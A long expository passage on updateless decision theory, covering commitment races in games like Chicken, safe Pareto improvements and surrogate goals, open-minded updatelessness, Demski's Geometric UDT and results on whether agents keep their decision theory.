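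Soto accepted the correction and said that his "scared" agent had been a caricature. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but it uses its prior to decide beforehand whether its actions will depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash. This seems right, and it means that Yudkowsky's point, though correct, doesn't rule out the crash in Chicken. Two drivers with p at 0.6 may both be glad to find out what the other has done, since they have already adopted policies of going straight whatever they find.

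Yudkowsky answered the problem of races more directly in a reply to Kokotajlo. Suppose he and another player must split $10, he considers $5 each fair, and the other player demands $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average to the other player, who gains nothing by being greedy, and no earlier commitment can change that. He thought commitment races could occur only between agents that behave like idiots when they face someone who seems committed.

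Soto objected that the other player can use the same method, checking what Yudkowsky considers fair and punishing him more the further this is from its own idea of fairness. That gives Yudkowsky a reason to change his mind. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would play in a way that rewards being one step more devious than the opponent, and said he would refuse bad offers from anyone who tried. Soto pointed out that whoever refuses loses money too.

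The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. Someone who always carries out threats can enslave a companion on a desert island by threatening to blow them both up, and the companion can escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit held that it is rational to become such a person. But if the threatener forgets this and makes the threat anyway, he thought it irrational to ignore it and die. An updateless theorist would reject that conclusion, since ignoring the threat is part of the plan that looked best beforehand. This is the same disagreement as the one over whether to pay in a counterfactual mugging.

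A policy of refusal also deters only those who take it into account before they commit. An opponent that expected someone more willing to give in may already have committed, leading to a fight that neither side wanted. Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, said he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even one stated as informally as UDT 1.1. He thought it possible that the answer is just for everyone to race as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't resolve a basic structural issue, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have.

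Soto thought that superintelligent agents' ability to do other things that seem impossible to people was a poor reason to expect them to find the solution themselves. As a Go player improves, it becomes easier for them to beat a human but not to beat a copy of themselves. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, since smarter players find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. Soto thought the chance that most superintelligences would coordinate easily was below one half. He gave no model for this estimate, and he recognised that ways of cooperating might improve faster than ways of cheating.

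### A driver that proves theorems

A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* proposed a version of UDT that looks for proofs of the form "if I take action a, I get at least u" and takes the action with the highest guaranteed u. With the payoffs used here, swerving always guarantees 1. Going straight guarantees 4 if the agent can prove that the other driver will swerve, and otherwise guarantees nothing. So the agent swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will.

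This agent swerves against a copy of itself, although neither copy can prove that the other will swerve. It also swerves against a driver that always goes straight, but goes straight against one that swerves whenever its opponent provably won't. Dai pointed out that a human with far less computing power could beat the agent by going straight.

The commenter conceded the point because Dai can, in one respect, predict the agent better than it can predict itself. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Dai is reasoning from outside the system, so he can assume that it is consistent. He then knows that it contains no false proof that he will swerve, and therefore that the agent won't go straight.

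The case supports those who worry about races, because stubbornness is an advantage in it. But it does not show that anyone would have to hurry, since Dai knows his opponent's program exactly and can take as long as he likes to decide.

### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues mainly that agents need not hurry to commit. An agent must commit before it simulates the other side and reads the other's commitment, and before its own reasoning takes too much computation for others to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so the agent can think for a very long time about what to demand, as long as it doesn't imagine its counterpart too accurately.

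The post also proposed a way to keep mistakes small. Each side commits to a share of a pie without seeing the other's commitment. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Without the second penalty, a player could claim 70% in the hope of meeting an opponent who gives in, and lose nothing by it. The shares settle at 47% each, so a two-point overlap in the claims destroys six points of the pie.

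The same rule becomes much harsher as the overlap grows. If both claim 60%, each ends up with 20%, and if both claim two thirds, nothing is left. It would leave A and B above, who have rival ideas of fairness, with about 57% and 28%. About 15% of the pie is wasted, which is still much better than war. But both sides would need to have adopted the rule, and their claims would need to be fairly close to begin with.

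Within days the post's author had found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to anyone who became immovable without knowing about the exception. Since the exception applies only to agents it could not have influenced, it doesn't encourage anyone to become immovable, and it avoids some fights. But if many agents reason like this, becoming immovable in ignorance becomes advantageous after all, and the race to commit resumes. A commenter argued that refusing to yield to an immovable opponent punishes the earlier decision to become one, which makes such decisions rarer. The author thought this might be right, but it depends on whether the earlier decision-maker could foresee the refusal. The author had put the chance that the original solution worked at 75%, but now claimed only that it might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

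### Making conflict cheaper

Another line of work keeps the agents' demands as they are and tries to reduce the damage when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group that studies conflict between AIs), the idea began with unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. In that early version, an agent adopts a "surrogate goal", something it did not previously care about, so that others will threaten that instead of its original goals. If someone carries out the threat, the original goals are not harmed.

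A second version is renegotiation. Each agent submits a program that bargains as it would have done anyway. If that would end in conflict and both programs have a renegotiation clause, each proposes a better outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, found that under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to renegotiate, and that in games like Chicken this guarantees each player at least what it would get by giving in completely. With the payoffs used here, each driver would get at least 1 where it would otherwise have got 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements based on promises that the players can later check were kept.

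This approach is attractive because the agents need not agree about what is fair, but making crashes less harmful may encourage reckless driving. Take two drivers who each put p at 0.4. Without renegotiation, committing is worth 1.6 and waiting 1.8, so both wait, both swerve and each gets 3. Now suppose renegotiation makes a crash worth 1 to each driver. Committing is then worth 4(0.4) + 0.6, or 2.2, so both go straight and each gets 1. The improvement is "safe" for any given pair of strategies, but it changes which strategies the drivers choose. In April 2026 CLR listed this among its open problems, noting that agents may agree to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the others to demand more.

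CLR expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. It mainly worries that the AIs, or the people in charge of them, will accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from ever changing its goals without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach anyone to ask. CLR also plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments.

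### How far priors would have to agree

In September 2023 Dai listed the problems raised by work on UDT and concluded that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised. He wrote that commitment races extended into logical time, that nobody knew how to make the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work, and that games raised more confusing problems for UDT than any that causal decision theory faces. Suppose that members of a mostly updateless population are paired at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A few unrecognised causal decision theorists would do better than the rest, because they would defect while their partners cooperated, expecting to meet other updateless agents. As far as Dai knew, none of the problems on his list had a definitive solution and most were wide open, and he was no longer sure that UDT, the theory he had founded, was on the right track.

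Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, was more hopeful, and replied with some then unpublished results. Each of her agents starts by demanding the best payoff it can imagine, then gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee its members what they still ask for. If two such agents lower their demands at about the same rate, they reach an efficient outcome, meaning that neither can do better unless the other does worse. In Chicken with the payoffs used here, two identical agents both swerve. If their rates are very different, they may do much worse, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they may both defect. With three or more players, even identical agents can fail to reach an efficient outcome.

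Kosoy also considered agents that can choose how stubbornly to haggle. This choice resembles a game of Chicken in which conceding slowly corresponds to going straight, much as Soto's argument would suggest. The results were provisional, and Kosoy corrected some of her own earlier claims while presenting them, but they provide a condition for coordination that one can examine, rather than a general hope that clever agents will coordinate.

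Soto allowed that the problem of races might almost disappear for the priors that real-world agents are likely to have, even if no method works for all priors. Shared experience should bring agents' expectations closer together, as Demski had noted it does for people, but agents might commit before they have had enough of it.

The dispute therefore depends on whether agents' beliefs would agree closely enough when commitment first becomes attractive. A proof that agents with a wide range of priors reach compatible demands before any of them wants to commit would largely vindicate Yudkowsky. A model in which capable learners with realistic priors still lock themselves into a clash because of how they learn would do the same for Soto's side. The Chicken example above is far from such a model, because it assumes that both drivers put p at 0.6.

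## Proposals for agents that learn and stay partly updateless

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* ends by suggesting that an agent could perhaps learn to be updateless. Its designers would look for a way of learning that leads the agent to UDT's answers in the problems UDT gets right, such as counterfactual mugging, rather than expect a fixed prior to make everything turn out well. Demski thought this might even help people get behind the same veil of ignorance, since veils that accurately reflect the possibilities are more likely to match. He didn't know whether it would help agents coordinate more generally, and he didn't specify a learning method.

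### Updating on calculations only

The simplest compromise is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Demski was leaning this way in 2019, though he was uneasy about it. He gave no example of why the two are hard to separate, but a counterfactual mugging that depends on a distant digit of pi provides one. If one agent computes the digit and another reads it in a printed table, and both follow the compromise, the first refuses to pay and the second pays, even though both know the digit.

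A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* still thought this was the natural place to draw the line. An agent that always acts on its own calculations never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it has no reason to commit itself before thinking. It still pays when Omega tosses an ordinary coin, and it can cooperate in real-life prediction problems. It does badly if muggings often depend on mathematics, but the commenter doubted that they would. An agent that expected such a mugging could also bind itself in advance, for example by building another agent to act for it.

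Soto first objected that the line is blurred, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that no sharp boundary separates truths of logic and meaning from truths that depend on experience. Another participant replied that the difference is real, because even a reasoner with unlimited computing power can learn from observation which of several consistent worlds it is in, whereas a mathematical question has only one right answer from the start. Soto wasn't sure that the blur would matter in practice, and a designer could presumably make a rule about printed tables.

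His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that others may not respect the line. They can bully such an agent in Chicken, as they can any updateful driver, so they still have a reason to commit themselves. Soto said he would follow the rule if he were sure that everyone else would, but he doubted that they would. Binding oneself in advance doesn't solve the problem in general either, because it runs into his trade-off again.

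The commenter was willing to accept some losses in return for a theory under which agents are never punished for thinking. How good this trade-off is depends on how many bullies there are. Soto thought it highly likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe in practice, and if he is right, the trade-off looks fairly good.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

The LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, applies the term to theories that allow some changes to the prior without fully updating on evidence. The term comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which is about agents that have failed to think of something. For example, a board game player who has never heard of a rule has no opinion about it, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

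When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have held at the start had it known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent keeps following its original policy.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken. A predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. The predictor goes straight instead, and Alice considers for the first time that some predictors are crazy and always go straight.

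Let c be the probability of a crazy predictor in her revised prior. Her original policy is now worth −10c, while a policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above one tenth. If she considers both kinds of predictor equally likely, her original policy is worth −5, so she swerves.

But a normal predictor can foresee this too. It goes straight in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues found that no agent can both always choose the best policy according to its revised prior and be immune to this kind of manipulation. They preferred the first property. That seems right if crazy predictors are a serious possibility, because an Alice who can't be manipulated will crash into them.

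Soto thought that open-minded updatelessness did not remove his trade-off and that it only explored which partial commitments seemed most robust. A defender answered that if an agent knows a specific reason why others would punish its open-mindedness, the theory can itself recommend a fixed policy. The defender added that if the agent knows of no such reason, expecting harm would be arbitrary. Macé and colleagues set logical uncertainty aside, so their proposal doesn't address Demski's complaint about agents that learn by thinking. They also acknowledged that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for example because others can predict a fixed policy more easily.

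### Paying every week

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) applies the idea to ordinary facts. Omega tosses a fair coin once, and the agent loses. Omega then asks for $100 every week, each time because of that same toss. If the agent had won, Omega would have given it $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid after losing.

Each payment has an expected value of ½(10,000) − ½(100), or $4,950, under the prior. That value is the same every week, so UDT pays forever. The agent has lost $5,200 after a year, $52,000 after ten years and $260,000 after fifty. Demski assumes that the agent can afford this and that it values money now slightly more than money later, so the totals over all future weeks are finite. If each week's money counts for 0.1% less than the previous week's, the endless payments cost the equivalent of $100,000 today, against a gain of $10 million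 in the other branch, so UDT still pays.

Demski expected many readers to pay happily at first and to feel foolish by the hundredth week. He proposed a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent may be updateless about recent information but must eventually update on it. At any time, the agent follows UDT using a prior that includes everything it had learned up to some earlier date, and that date moves forward without limit.

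Suppose the result of the toss enters the prior after two years. The agent then pays 104 times, loses $10,400 and stops. In the other branch it would have collected $1.04 million, while an agent that paid forever would have kept collecting indefinitely. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent can keep paying, because the latest result is always too recent to have entered the prior. The condition doesn't specify the length of the delay, so the designer faces much the same choice as with f in policy selection.

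The proposal by Macé and colleagues would not by itself stop the payments, because the agent was aware from the beginning that the coin could land either way. One of the original proposers commented that they had meant the prior to change only when the agent thought of new possibilities or reflected on how to set priors.

A commenter observed that the weekly mugging is much like a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and he came to prefer another from the same essay. In that example, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of finding itself on Earth and a 50% chance of finding itself in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully. If being willing to pay in a mugging on Earth is worth $450, as before, and the lizards offer $1,000 for being unwilling, these are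 worth $225 and $500 in expectation under the prior, so the agent refuses to pay on Earth. It keeps refusing no matter how much evidence it gathers that there are no lizards.

UDT's answers to the standard puzzles therefore depend on a prior that already fits the puzzle. A realistic agent has to start with a broad prior, which includes many strange worlds, and learn which problem it faces. A commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might avoid apples for life in the hope of a reward from God. Demski replied that the ordinary Bayesian can at least lower the probability of such a God as evidence comes in. For UDT only the prior probability counts, and he saw no reason why a preference for simple hypotheses would rule out the lizards.

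Demski argued that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good. This was his answer to the obvious defence of UDT, which is that it departs from the best play in the actual world only for a good reason, and that an agent that updates will wish it had bound itself not to update. Suppose people want to build an AI that follows UDT, and have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates. If the AI simply gives each candidate a weight of one half, the result will be a catastrophe according to one of them. People would surely want the AI to find out which prior was really theirs and use it. Demski argued that people are in the same position themselves, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

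Another commenter thought the same problem would recur, since someone could punish an agent for updating on which beliefs it endorses, just as for updating on anything else. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when it does. He also suggested that an agent could pay Omega some of the time to keep part of the benefit. The commenter replied that the agent must still either make or refuse each payment. This is true, but an agent can reasonably want to limit its losses in each branch even if it can't avoid them.

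### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski used a small calculation to support paying some of the time. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. The agent's possible selves in the two branches bargain by Nash's rule, and each expects to get nothing if they fail to agree, so they maximise the product of their final wealth. The agent therefore pays twice, which leaves the two selves with $20,500 and $300, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times would give 6.1 million, and paying five times would give zero because the losing self would have nothing left.

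Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops this into a decision rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and calculates the expected utility of behaving updatefully under each one. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product, across hypotheses, of the gains over these fallback values.

His example is an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and that will be able to tell which within three seconds of being switched on. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If people care only about their own world, UDT learns what they value and provides it. But values may be "nosy", so that people who love puppies also want them in the world where people love rainbows, even though that world isn't real. The table gives the results if people care equally about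 both worlds under either hypothesis.

| Policy | Value if people love rainbows | Value if people love puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| In each world, what its people love | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT makes rainbows everywhere, even after seeing that people love puppies. Under Geometric UDT the fallback is the last row, and no policy or mixture of policies does better for one hypothesis without doing worse for the other, so the AI gives people what they love. This scores 5 points lower by its original prior, but both hypotheses get something. The policy is also one of the best under a slightly different prior that gives rainbows a weight of about 47%. Demski calls this kind of prior "fair", as opposed to the agent's honest one.

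One commenter thought that rainbows everywhere was the right answer. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds described what people want. But he was assuming that people have true values they can't yet state, and he wanted a guarantee that the AI would do well by those values, whatever they are. They disagreed about whether an agent should ever pass up the highest expected value for such a guarantee.

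Geometric UDT also has difficulty with the problem that made UDT attractive, because whether the agent pays depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If both sides of Omega's coin belong to one hypothesis, the agent pays every time. If they count as separate hypotheses, the agent never pays, because under the fallback it would keep its $500 on the losing side. The earlier calculation had the agent pay twice only because it set the fallback at zero.

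Demski also acknowledged that the rule fails when two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, because neither can gain without the other losing. The product is then zero at best, so the rule can't distinguish a policy that helps all the other hypotheses from the fallback. In a very broad set, every hypothesis might have such an opposite. He suggested that the agent could limit bargaining to a "winning coalition" that very probably includes human values, but he did not work this out.

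### Whether an updateless agent would keep its theory

When Demski defended open-mindedness in 2024, he knew of no proof that UDT tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) offered several proofs, which they call mathematical sketches. Each gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's rewards depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to resolder its own circuits and then act as the altered robot would have. In a fair world the two policies are equally good, so the agent doesn't need to modify itself. But UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one enormous calculation, so unlike a realistic agent, it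 never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, as Dai's two copies did. An agent using it would then want to become a UDT 1.1 agent. One theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this assumption because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

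In their most ambitious theorem, the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later but not what it will then do. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response and can't trigger another self-modification.
- Forcing a later action by self-modification is worth the same as taking that action anyway.
- The agent is certain that its separate choices will fit together.
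- The agent expects its later best choice to turn out at least as well as the best option it could name now.

The last assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

The fairness assumption is also open to question. In the comments on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a commenter compared a person who programs an AI to take a certain action with a superintelligence that decides a thousand years later whether to take it. The person's choice is probably stronger evidence about what other people do, and the superintelligence's choice about what other superintelligences do. Since UDT takes account of what a choice implies about similar agents, the two choices may differ in value. Demski accepted that a theorem would have to rule this out. He saw such theorems as tests of whether a theory gives sane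 results in easy cases.

None of these results answers Demski's 2019 objection. They assume a fixed prior and exact expected values, so the agent never has to learn by thinking. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible". The theorems also concern whether one agent trusts itself, and they don't help two agents with different priors coordinate.

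Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and pays $100 if it lands tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT uses them to estimate the bias and pays unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the practice tosses. So UDT already learns from evidence when it has no reason not to, and Demski and colleagues want a better theory to treat calculations the same way.

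It is hard to say what an agent "observes" when it thinks. One suggestion is that it observes its entire new state of belief, but a sentence describing that state is far too long for the agent's earlier self to have assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat found a way around this size problem in unpublished work, but the remaining steps are conjectures.

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) mentions an earlier tiling result for agents based on logical inductors, also by a colleague named Sam, but calls it limited. Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He still saw the folk theorem as an obstacle to cooperation between agents.

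In January 2026 he reported that he had run a project on tiling with four mentees the previous spring and had published a second paper, which he considered an incremental improvement. The paper no longer treats self-modifications as a special class of actions whose effects are certain, and instead lets any action carry some risk of disrupting the agent's computation. His main hope for 2026 was that Eisenstat's new theory of concepts would help describe agents whose basic concepts change as they learn.

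### Which facts bear on what an agent values

In February 2026 Demski wrote an essay for friends who did not see the appeal of UDT. He rejected the view that updateful theories judge actions while UDT judges policies, and that each is right about its own question. He proposed testing a decision procedure by putting it into a problem and seeing how well it does on average, provided the beliefs given to the agent match what actually happens in that problem.

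There is more than one way to make that condition exact. If Omega may imagine the agent seeing things that never happen, UDT does best. If even an imagined agent must have accurate beliefs about whether what it sees is real, the condition favours updateful theories. Demski preferred the first version but thought both had some merit. He also saw a drawback in UDT, which is that someone has to supply the prior and decide which mathematical truths it should contain.

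He then sketched a view on which an agent should be updateful about facts that bear on what it ought to value, and updateless about the rest. An agent with no doubts about its values would be fully updateless, while one that treated every fact as a moral fact would be fully updateful. An agent that cared only about the real world could therefore refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging, because the coin would settle part of what it cares about. Demski had not worked out the details, but the main distinction in this view is no longer the one between calculations and observations, which he had been uncomfortable making in 2019.
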